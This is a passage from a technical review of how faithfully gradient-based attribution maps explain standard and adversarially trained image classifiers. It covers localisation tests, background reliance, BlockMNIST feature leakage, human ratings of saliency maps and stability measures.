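The gain from robust training depends heavily on the architecture, and was largest where the standard model's gradient scored worst. In the pointing game, the gradient's score rose from 64.5 to 86.2 per cent for ResNet-50 but only from 76.5 to 79.9 per cent for AlexNet. With Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the robust AlexNet scored slightly lower than the standard one.

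The two ResNet-50s trained on both original and attacked images mostly scored between the standard and robust models. Their gradients scored 73.2 and 75.6 per cent in the pointing game. These two networks were about as accurate and confident as the standard one, so lower accuracy or confidence doesn't explain all of the robust models' gain.

Across all networks and methods, the localisation tests had rank correlations of only −0.10 to 0.18 with Deletion and Insertion, which test the effect of changing pixels. The pointing game and box overlap had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. These low correlations with Deletion and Insertion are only weak evidence against the localisation tests, because Deletion and Insertion scores largely followed each network's confidence. However, a good localisation score can't replace a test of what happens when pixels change.

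### A change in the model or in the gradient

The robust models' higher scores seem to come from the gradient rather than from greater reliance on the object. Greater reliance should also raise the scores of other attribution methods, but Grad-CAM's scores hardly changed, and three of the four perturbation methods scored slightly lower for the robust models on both tests. Box scores can also rise without any change to the model, as Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found when they used the decision boundary to compute a standard network's maps.

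RISE is an exception. It uses no gradients, but its box overlap was higher for the robust model in all five pairs, rising from 52.6 to 65.8 per cent for ResNet-50. The settings may explain this, because Nourelahi and colleagues tuned RISE separately for each network. They chose masks made from a grid of six or seven cells per side for the standard networks but only three or four for the robust ones. Coarser masks produce larger blobs in the attribution map, which may fill a box better without pointing at the object more often, and RISE's pointing-game score did not rise. On a second set of images, including some that the networks misclassified, RISE's overlap was lower for the robust AlexNet and MobileNet than for the standard versions.

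The lack of change in Grad-CAM is weaker evidence than it seems. In a ResNet-50, its map of a 224-by-224-pixel image has only 7 by 7 cells, and each cell responds to an area much larger than itself. A cell over a bird can therefore be active partly because of the branch next to it. The scores also had little room to improve, since Grad-CAM pointed at the object in 91.95 per cent of images for both the standard and the robust ResNet-50. Two models could differ in how much they use the background and still have nearly identical Grad-CAM maps. An experimenter has to change the object and the background separately to detect such a difference.

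### Noise on the object and on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, directly measured how sensitive classifiers are to noise in an object and in its background. They built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as "bird", "ship" and "truck", and hired people to trace the outline of each object. They then added random noise to only the object or only the background, at seven strengths, with ten trials of each on about 5,000 test images.

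Let $a_{fg}$ be a model's accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest accuracy gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time with a noisy background and 60 per cent with a noisy object, its score is $0.2/0.6 \approx 0.33$. A model that is less resistant to noise, with accuracies of 50 and 30 per cent, has the same gap of 20 points but a score of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.

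The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups tested, which included vision transformers and networks trained without class labels. They scored much lower than standard ResNets. Training with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1 and 3 gave about the same result. The pattern also held when Moayeri and colleagues made the total size of the noise equal in the foreground and background, so that a large background did not receive more of it.

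Noise disrupts fine texture more than large outlines, though, so a model that recognises objects by their outlines may stay accurate when noise covers the object, even without relying on the background. But the robust ResNets were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues painted the background grey, which left the object untouched.

In the same study, the overlap between Grad-CAM's coarse maps and the traced objects was similar across models, although the models' sensitivity to the background differed greatly. By several measures, the robust ResNets' maps matched the object well even though these models had the lowest foreground sensitivity. Scores for how well Grad-CAM maps match the object therefore can't show whether robust training changed a model's reliance on it.

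### Later confirmation and dispute

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, extended the comparison to 20 adversarially trained networks, using five $\ell_2$ and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets each for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from either other images of the same class or random images. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a model depends on backgrounds typical of the class.

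Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models had a larger gap than the standard models, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models did. The random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by a relative 9.7 per cent, and that of a ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 by a relative 18.9 per cent. In another test, the models had to tell land birds from water birds after training on images in which 95 per cent of the birds appeared on the matching background. Putting the birds on the wrong background reduced accuracy more for all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models than for the standard ones.

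A simple linear model can explain the difference between the norms. As in the one-layer model of Chalasani and colleagues, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can shift the score of a model with weights $w$ by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ under the $\ell_2$ norm. If a background feature always has the same value as an object feature in the training data, weights of $(1, 0)$, which use only the object, and $(0.5, 0.5)$, which use both, give the same predictions. An $\ell_2$ attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon$ in the first case but only by about $0.71\epsilon$ in the second, so robust training favours using the background as well. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon$ in both cases, so robust training under $\ell_\infty$ favours the background only if it varies over a wider range than the object feature. For example,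 if the background feature is always twice the object feature, the weights $(0, 0.5)$ make the same predictions, and the attacker can shift the score by only $0.5\epsilon$.

Real images don't divide so neatly into object and background features, but the theoretical model predicts the weaker and less consistent effect of $\ell_\infty$ training. On a dataset covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative sensitivity to the regions that define the class fell as the perturbation budget grew for $\ell_2$ models but not for $\ell_\infty$ models. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suspect that with so many varied classes, background features are too easy for an attacker to change.

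A larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), found almost no difference. It measured "object focus" by replacing backgrounds with those of other classes and recording the loss of accuracy. Over 11 matched pairs, object focus averaged 0.94 for standard networks and 0.93 for adversarially trained ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The networks were larger than the ResNets in the earlier studies, with 86 million parameters on average compared with about 24 million for a ResNet-50. Their size or a different mix of training norms could explain the disagreement.

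None of the three studies found that robust training makes a model rely more on the object, and ResNets seem to rely on it less after $\ell_2$ training. The higher localisation scores of robust models' gradients therefore need another explanation.

### When a higher score is evidence of faithfulness

One possible explanation is speckle, because the pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in a map. Suppose the object fills 2,500 of a map's 12,500 pixels, its scores are on average 0.5 higher than those of the background, and every score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest pixel then lies on the object only about 65 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels raises this to more than 99 per cent. Zhang and colleagues slightly blurred their gradient maps for a similar reason. A robust model's gradient has less speckle, so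 the model could score many points higher in the pointing game even if its scores were, on average, no more concentrated on the object.

Such a gain can still be a gain in faithfulness. The standard ResNet-50 kept about nine tenths of its accuracy on random backgrounds, so it mostly relies on the object, and an accurate map should usually point there. Its gradient missed the box in 35 per cent of the images that the network classified correctly. The highest pixel of that map is therefore often misleading about which part of the picture mattered, and a map that points at the object more often is probably more accurate. This reasoning works because the random-background test had already established what the model uses.

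The robust model may also use different features of the same object. Hesse and colleagues tested networks on images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. On average, standard networks followed the shape in 29% of decisions and robust networks in 72%. A model that uses outlines could have a gradient that traces them, so its map could point at the object more reliably even if the model relies on the object no more than a standard model does. In that case, both models' maps could be equally faithful.

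If the model uses the background, as with the husky in the snow, a high score is evidence that the map is wrong. Choe and colleagues add that there may be no threshold that separates the object from its surroundings. For example, if water is better evidence for "duck" than the duck's feet are, a correct map ranks the water above the feet. Zhang and colleagues listed a map for "sink" as a failure because it marked the tap, although the classifier may well have learned to recognise sinks by their taps.

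Some attribution methods are designed to find such cues. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region that the prediction depends on, whether or not it belongs to the object. For this reason, Fong and Vedaldi, who introduced the method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), did not expect it to be especially competitive at localisation. It came last on both localisation tests in the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, but that alone doesn't make it the least faithful of the eight methods.

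The opposite case, in which a map marks the object but the model relies on it less, may already have occurred. Earlier work found that the attention maps of self-supervised transformers, which learn from images without labels, closely follow the outlines of objects. Yet Hesse and colleagues found that object focus averaged 0.88 in self-supervised networks where only the final layer was newly trained, and 0.93 in standard ones. They took this as a sign that attention maps may not be reliable explanations.

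Human-drawn boxes would be more informative if the experimenter first separated the images that the model classifies correctly on several different backgrounds from those where a new background changes its answer. A faithful attribution method should point at the object more often in the first group. A method that scores equally high in both groups is finding objects regardless of what the model uses. Comparing robust and standard models by the difference between the two groups' scores would also be fairer than comparing their overall scores, because one model may rely more on the background than the other.

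## Tests on data whose true features are known

Experimenters can avoid some of the uncertainty of human-drawn boxes by making images in which only certain pixels carry information about the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does this by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The class depends only on the shape, and the networks are about 99 per cent accurate, so an attribution map that marks the background counts as wrong.

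High accuracy proves that a network uses the shape, but the background may still affect its output. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a network may not use the features the experimenter planted. Both cautions matter for BlockMNIST, the main planted-feature dataset researchers have used to compare robust and standard models.

### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues created BlockMNIST because their retraining test, DiffROAR, could not show which features a network had learned. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other, in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, which looks the same in both classes. The design imitates how objects in photographs appear in different places and share simple patterns, such as edges, with their backgrounds.

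Shah and colleagues trained a standard and a robust version of both a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network on these images. The $\ell_2$ budget was 2 for the robust ResNet-18 and 4 for the robust fully connected network. The standard and robust models all reached 99.99 per cent test accuracy, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain a difference between their maps. When the researchers set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image, and they concluded that the networks relied only on the digit.

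The standard models' gradients nevertheless marked both blocks, while the robust models' gradients marked only the digit. A much larger share of the top-ranked pixels fell in the null block for the standard models than for the robust ones. The same contrast appeared when the models had to tell 2 from 4, tell 3 from 7, or recognise all ten digits.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard model's gradients are large both at an image's informative features and at the places where such features appear in other images. They called this feature leakage. In BlockMNIST, the digit is in the lower block half the time, so the lower block would have large gradients even when it contains only the null patch.

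To test this, they made BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. The standard models' gradients now marked only the digit. The null patch had not changed, so its lines alone could not have caused the large gradients on it in the first experiment.

Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top learned to detect the digit only in the top block. Their accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 55 per cent when the digit was in the lower block, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image.

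Shah and colleagues also considered whether a standard model's gradients are noisy because they retain some randomness from the initial weights. On their four real image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training, and the two were uncorrelated, so leftover randomness is unlikely to explain the noise.

They then proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input consists of $d$ blocks, where $d$ is even. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is 1 or −1. The last $d/2$ blocks never contain the pattern. Every block also contains random noise less than $1/(10d)$ the size of the pattern.

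The network has one hidden layer of rectifiers, and the theorem treats this layer as infinitely wide. According to earlier work by Chizat and Bach, if gradient descent on both layers of such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier. For a given size of weights, this classifier makes the score of the least clear-cut training example as decisive as possible. Theorem 1 establishes that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the following form at every input:

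$$\big\|(\nabla_x \mathcal L)_j\big\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for blocks } j = 1, \dots, d/2,\\ 0 & \text{for blocks } j = d/2+1, \dots, d.\end{cases}$$

The gradient is equally large in every block where the pattern can appear, and zero in the others. It therefore shows which blocks are useful across the dataset, but not which block contains the pattern in a given input. The theorem does not rule out other max-margin classifiers with different gradients, and does not cover deep networks or networks of finite width. For robust training, Shah and colleagues had only a conjecture.

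### An example with ten coordinates

The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. One of the first five coordinates is 1 or −1, matching the label, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five coordinates,

$$S(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5,$$

has the correct sign for every input. Its derivative is 1 for each of the first five coordinates and 0 for the rest, whichever coordinate carries the label. This is the pattern in Theorem 1, and the classifier in its proof is indeed a function of this sum.

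Now suppose that $x_1 = 1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.35. The attacker can lower the first five coordinates by 0.35 each, which lowers the sum by 1.75. The score falls from 1 to −0.75, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

A function that ignores small values can withstand this attack. Let

$$T(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} h(x_i), \qquad h(t) = \begin{cases} t - 0.5 & \text{if } t > 0.5,\\ t + 0.5 & \text{if } t < -0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

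Before the attack, the score is 0.5. The attack can lower $x_1$ only to 0.65, which contributes 0.15, and the other coordinates stay too small to contribute, so the score remains positive. The derivative of $T$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for every other coordinate, so the gradient map marks only the coordinate that carries the label.

Trained networks behaved in much the same way as these two illustrative functions. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on this dataset, and both the standard and the robust ones classified every test input correctly. The standard network's gradient was equally large on all five informative coordinates. The gradient of the network trained to resist an attack of 0.35 was clearly largest on the coordinate with the label.

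The example also points to why standard training may produce a network that uses the sum $S$ instead of $T$. Two hidden units can compute $S$ for all five positions, while $T$ needs two units for each position. If the weights are limited in size as in the theorem, $S$ separates the classes with a margin of about 0.20 and $T$ with a margin of only about 0.02. Without an attacker, $T$ has no advantage that makes up for its smaller margin.

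Shah and colleagues conjectured that, for budgets close to 0.5, robust training leads to a function much like $T$ but with a threshold of one third. That threshold cannot be right with five informative coordinates, because an attack larger than 0.4 would defeat the function, while $T$ withstands any attack below 0.5. The error does not affect the main idea, because the gradient would mark the same coordinate with either threshold.

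### Sensitivity and contribution

Shah and colleagues took these results as evidence that robust models' gradients are more faithful. But in the ten-coordinate example, both gradients are exact derivatives, and they differ because the functions differ. If $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.1, $S$ rises by 0.1 and $T$ does not change. The gradient of $S$ therefore correctly shows that $x_2$ can affect the output.

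The gradient of $S$ is misleading only if it is read as an explanation of what produced the current output. The output is sensitive to $x_2$, but $x_2$ contributes nothing to it because its value is already 0. The opposite mismatch, saturation, occurs when an important feature has a tiny gradient because the output has levelled off. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found that saturation was widespread in the networks they studied.

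For $S$, Gradient times Input gives the correct contributions without any change to the model. These are the maps for the input with $x_1 = 1$:

| Map | $x_1$ | $x_2$ to $x_5$ | $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $S$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times Input for $S$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of $T$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times Input for $T$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DiffROAR would still strongly favour $T$ if it used the plain gradient. Suppose the experimenter keeps one coordinate out of ten. For $T$, the top-ranked coordinate always carries the label, so a new classifier reaches 100 per cent accuracy. The bottom-ranked coordinate is always 0, which gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the score is 50 points. For $S$, five coordinates tie for first place. If the experimenter breaks the tie at random, the top-ranked coordinate carries the label one time in five. The new classifier reaches 60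 per cent accuracy, and the score is 10 points.

The score for $S$ is low but positive. Leakage of the kind in Theorem 1 makes a ranking less informative, but does not rank useless coordinates above useful ones. So it does not explain why standard ResNets had negative DiffROAR scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

Shah and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that standard models' gradients "incorporate counterfactual changes in the null block" and that this seems natural in hindsight. But people normally use an attribution map to find which regions of a particular image mattered for the prediction. Digit-like marks over the null patch could easily lead them to conclude that the patch was highly relevant.

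That is a good argument against reading a standard model's gradient as a map of contributions. As such a map, the gradient of $T$ is more faithful than the gradient of $S$, because the coordinate $T$ is sensitive to is also the one that contributes. But the argument does not show that robust training is the only remedy, since changing the attribution method works just as well in this example. It also does not show that the standard gradient contains an error.

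### Whether the null block affects the output

Multiplying by the input may not be enough on BlockMNIST, because the lines of the null patch have non-zero pixel values. Shah and colleagues tested five other attribution methods on the dataset: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and Occlusion. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer by fixed rules. Occlusion covers one small region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

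All five methods marked the null block in the standard models. In the robust models, they marked only the digit, except layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet-18.

The Occlusion result is especially informative because the method measures changes in the output directly. If covering part of the null patch changes a standard model's output, the output depends on the patch. Blanking the null block in the earlier check left the predictions unchanged, but a score can change considerably without changing the predicted class.

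A linear classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose it applies the same weights $w$ to both blocks:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x_{\text{top}} + w \cdot x_{\text{bottom}} - 2.$$

Suppose a positive score means the digit is a 1. The digit contributes 10 if it is a 1 and −10 if it is a 0, the null patch always contributes 2, and a constant of −2 cancels the patch's contribution, so the score is 10 or −10. If the experimenter blanks the null patch, the score becomes 8 or −12, and the prediction stays the same. The classifier is always right, and it responds to the null patch even though the patch contains no information about the label. A faithful map therefore has to mark both the digit and the patch, and a map that marked only the digit would be plausible but wrong. Knowing which pixels carry the label isn't enough to determine which pixels the model responds to.

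The noise test by Srinivas and colleagues gives more direct evidence that robust training changes the model, because it needed no attribution map. The test used the letter "A" as the uninformative block, and noise on the letter affected their robust model relatively less than their standard one. Together with the Occlusion maps, this suggests that at least part of the difference on BlockMNIST is real, in that the standard model's output depends more on the uninformative block and its map correctly shows this.

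The noise test does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from the gap between sensitivity and contribution. An experimenter could measure this by replacing first the null block and then the digit with a blank block, and recording the change in the score each time. If the null block accounted for 20 per cent of the total change in the standard model and 2 per cent in the robust one, maps that gave it those shares would be equally faithful. If it accounted for 2 per cent in both, the same maps would be faithful for the robust model but would overstate the block's contribution in the standard one.

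Experimenters who plant a misleading cue also need to check whether the model uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to the X-rays of one age group. They measured reliance on the tag by adding it to other X-rays and counting how often the model's prediction changed to that age group. They classed models as relying on the tag if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

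Adebayo and colleagues then compared gradient maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The structural similarity was 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal one, so the maps were little help in telling the two apart. They suggested that the weaknesses Shah and colleagues had found in standard models' gradients might explain some of their own surprising results. They did not test adversarially trained models, so it is unknown whether robust training would widen the gap.

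### How much leakage robust training removes

Shah and colleagues described robust gradients as marking the digit "exclusively", but a later measurement showed a more modest improvement. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) applied Integrated Gradients to BlockMNIST and measured leakage as the average length of the attribution vector for the null block, which would be zero for a model that ignored the block.

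The study compared two kinds of adversarial training, one using a single attack step (the fast gradient sign method) and the other using repeated steps. It also tested a penalty on large input gradients and a new penalty, introduced in the study, that discourages sharp changes in the sum of the exponentiated class scores.

| Training | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
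|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, one step | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, repeated steps | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| New penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |

Multi-step adversarial training reduced leakage by 37 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the one-step version. The input-gradient penalty made the model considerably more resistant to both attacks but reduced leakage by only 5 per cent. Yang and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness is not enough to suppress leakage. The standard model's leakage figure seems repeatable, since *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports 3.597 for an unmodified network with 99.17 per cent accuracy.

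These leakage scores are hard to compare across models because they do not measure the null block's attribution relative to the digit's. Integrated Gradients scores add up to a change in the model's output, so they shrink if the output shrinks. Halving all the weights and the constant in the linear classifier above would reduce the null patch's contribution from 2 to 1. Leakage would halve, although the patch would matter just as much relative to the digit. The 37 per cent reduction could therefore partly reflect smaller class scores in the robust model.

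Shah and colleagues' count of top-ranked pixels avoids this problem because multiplying a whole map by a constant does not change its ranking. The robust models' gradients also gave much less importance to the null block by this measure, so smaller scores alone cannot explain the improvement.

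## What people judge as a good map, measured against faithfulness

People find the attribution maps of robust models more convincing, but most of the tests described so far involved no human judges. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured both how people rated the maps and how well the maps predicted the effect of removing pixels, using the same networks.

### Ratings and removal scores on the same models

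Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi trained a standard and a robust convolutional network on each of the datasets Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They also trained a robust version with feature-map smoothing, which blurs the network's feature maps after the first block of layers and adds a learned mixture of the blurred maps to the originals.

In the human study, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision looked at gradient maps for 20 test images, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10. They saw the maps of all three networks in random order, without knowing which network had produced each one. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end they compared the three maps side by side.

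| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, mean rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust, mean rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The researchers measured faithfulness with ROAD, the removal test that needs no retraining. Their score is the average drop in the model's output as they remove the top-ranked pixels, so a higher score is better. For each dataset, they used 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

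| Dataset and map | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On the two datasets that the participants saw, adversarial training raised their ratings of gradient maps by about a point but raised the average ROAD score only from 0.21 to 0.22. The score could have risen further, since switching from the gradient to Integrated Gradients on the standard CIFAR-10 network raised it from 0.20 to 0.42.

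Integrated Gradients gained more from adversarial training, 0.07 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but nobody rated those maps. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better maps, because the score has no random baseline and would also rise if the model became more fragile to missing pixels. ROAD also favours smooth maps, which could explain why feature-map smoothing raised the gradient's score on ImageNette.

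The most worrying result is that participants trusted the robust networks' classifications more, although these networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images of both datasets. In some comments, participants complained that the standard maps were "highlighting irrelevant pixels", but they had no way of knowing which pixels were irrelevant to the model. They praised the smoothed maps with phrases such as "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility.

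The study would have been more informative if participants had also rated a decoy, such as an edge detector's outline of the image. If they rated the outline as highly as a robust model's map, their ratings would reflect only how the maps look. The study could also have asked participants to predict which of two changes to an image would alter the model's answer, since a faithful map should help with that.

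Bhusal and colleagues note that they tested only gradient-based maps, and only on fairly small datasets and convolutional networks. Their ImageNette results are also weak evidence about robust models, because the adversarially trained network classified only 12.2 per cent of images correctly under attack.

The reported p-values, some near $10^{-40}$, are too small to come from 65 pairs of average ratings. The tests probably treated several ratings by the same person as independent, which overstates the certainty. The differences in ratings are still large.

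### Stability depends on how it is measured

Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images and found that adversarial training made the maps more stable, and that smoothing helped further. They measured stability with SSIM, which tends to give high scores to sparse maps with large flat areas, so part of the improvement may come from sparsity.

By another measure, relative output stability, adversarial training made the maps less stable. This measure looks for the worst case among small changes to an image $x$ that leave the predicted class the same:

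$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution map, $z$ is the vector of logits, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high score means the map changes a lot while the logits barely change. For gradient maps, adversarial training worsened the score from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Gaussian smoothing lowered these scores to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77.

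The measure is biased against robust models, whose logits should change less under a small perturbation. Suppose a perturbation changes a standard model's map by 40 per cent and its logits by 0.2, and a robust model's map by 20 per cent and its logits by 0.05. Dividing the first change by the second gives scores of 2 and 4, so the robust model does worse even though its map changed half as much. Sparse maps have a further disadvantage because the formula divides each pixel's change by its original score. A pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a change of 200 per cent, although nobody would see it on the heatmap.

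The benefit of smoothing also depends on the filter. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian filter improved the robust network's score from 9.19 to 8.56, but a mean filter worsened it to 10.18 and a median filter to 11.94.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that adversarial training made maps more stable on small datasets, but that this advantage disappeared on larger ones. On ImageNet, they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value slightly and measured what share of the top-ranked pixels stayed the same. They argued that this measure is too strict, since moving a highlight by one pixel counts as a complete change. Their more tolerant version also counts a pixel if it falls within a 7-by-7 window around one of the other map's top-ranked pixels. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50s. DeepLIFT compares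 each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image.

| Map | Exact match, standard | Exact match, robust | Nearby match, standard | Nearby match, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The robust model's gradient was less stable on both measures, but its DeepLIFT map was much more stable. Whether the robust model loses its advantage on ImageNet therefore depends on the attribution method. The table covers only one pair of networks and one kind of perturbation.

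People may not notice much of this instability. Kamath and colleagues showed participants photographs of flowers, each with a map of the original image and a map of a perturbed copy. Participants preferred the original's map in only about 30 per cent of cases. In the other cases, they saw no difference between the two maps, thought both fitted the image, or preferred the map of the perturbed copy.

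Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual stability tests measure the network's robustness more than the attribution method's. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class for about half of the noisy copies. It is reasonable for a faithful map to change when the model responds so differently. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that are close together and for which the model gives the predicted class nearly the same logit. This removes some of the bias, but the logit is a poor measure of whether the model's output has changed.

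### The same predictions with a different gradient

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out what this means for attribution maps. Add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}.$$

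Adding the same smooth function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image but changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, the gradient can look like anything.

Take a classifier of two-pixel images with logits $S_1 = x_1$ and $S_2 = -x_1$, which ignores the second pixel. Now add $g(x) = 5(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ to both logits. The gradient of $g$ is $10x$, a brighter copy of the image. At the image $(0.2, 0.9)$, the gradients are:

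| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 9) |
| Logit of class 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 9) |
| Difference between the logits | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.48, 0) | (0.48, 0) |

The map of the first logit now gives most of the importance to a pixel that has no effect on the prediction. With a larger multiple of $g$, the map would become an almost perfect copy of the photograph, which people might well prefer. The gradients of the probability and of the logit difference are still zero at the second pixel. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also unaffected, and so is the gradient of a logit after subtracting the average of all the logits, because $g$ cancels.

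A removal test that measures the drop in a logit can miss the problem. In the altered classifier, setting the second pixel to zero lowers the first logit by 4.05, which makes the misleading map appear right, but the probability of class 1 stays at 0.60. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy.

They also described a way to distort loss gradients. Adding a ripple such as $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10. Here the output does depend on the pixel, but so slightly that the gradient does not predict the effect of a larger change.

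The logit shift shows what is possible, but not what training produces. It also can't account for the contrast between robust and standard models, because that contrast appears in loss gradients too. Tsipras and colleagues first observed the clean look in loss gradients, and Kim and colleagues used loss gradients in their retraining tests. Shah and colleagues used logits for their main results, but found the same contrast between ResNets when they used loss gradients. The argument does weaken any inference based only on how a logit map looks, including inferences from the maps that the 65 students rated.

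### An implicit model of the data

If a logit's gradient could look like anything, it is odd that trained networks produce recognisable maps at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that a classifier contains an implicit model of its data. Its logits can be read as unnormalised log-probabilities of images, so that $p(x \mid y=c) \propto e^{S_c(x)}$. The gradient of the logit is then the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class $c$, according to this implicit model:

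$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=c) = \nabla_x S_c(x).$$

On this account, a gradient map looks like the object when the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. But the map then shows what images of the class look like, which may differ from what the classifier uses to tell classes apart.

To test the idea, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network with score matching, a method from generative modelling, which brought its implicit model closer to the data by rewarding logits that fall when noise is added to a real image. They trained another with "anti-score-matching", which rewards the opposite, and a third with a penalty on large logit gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradient and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

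| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

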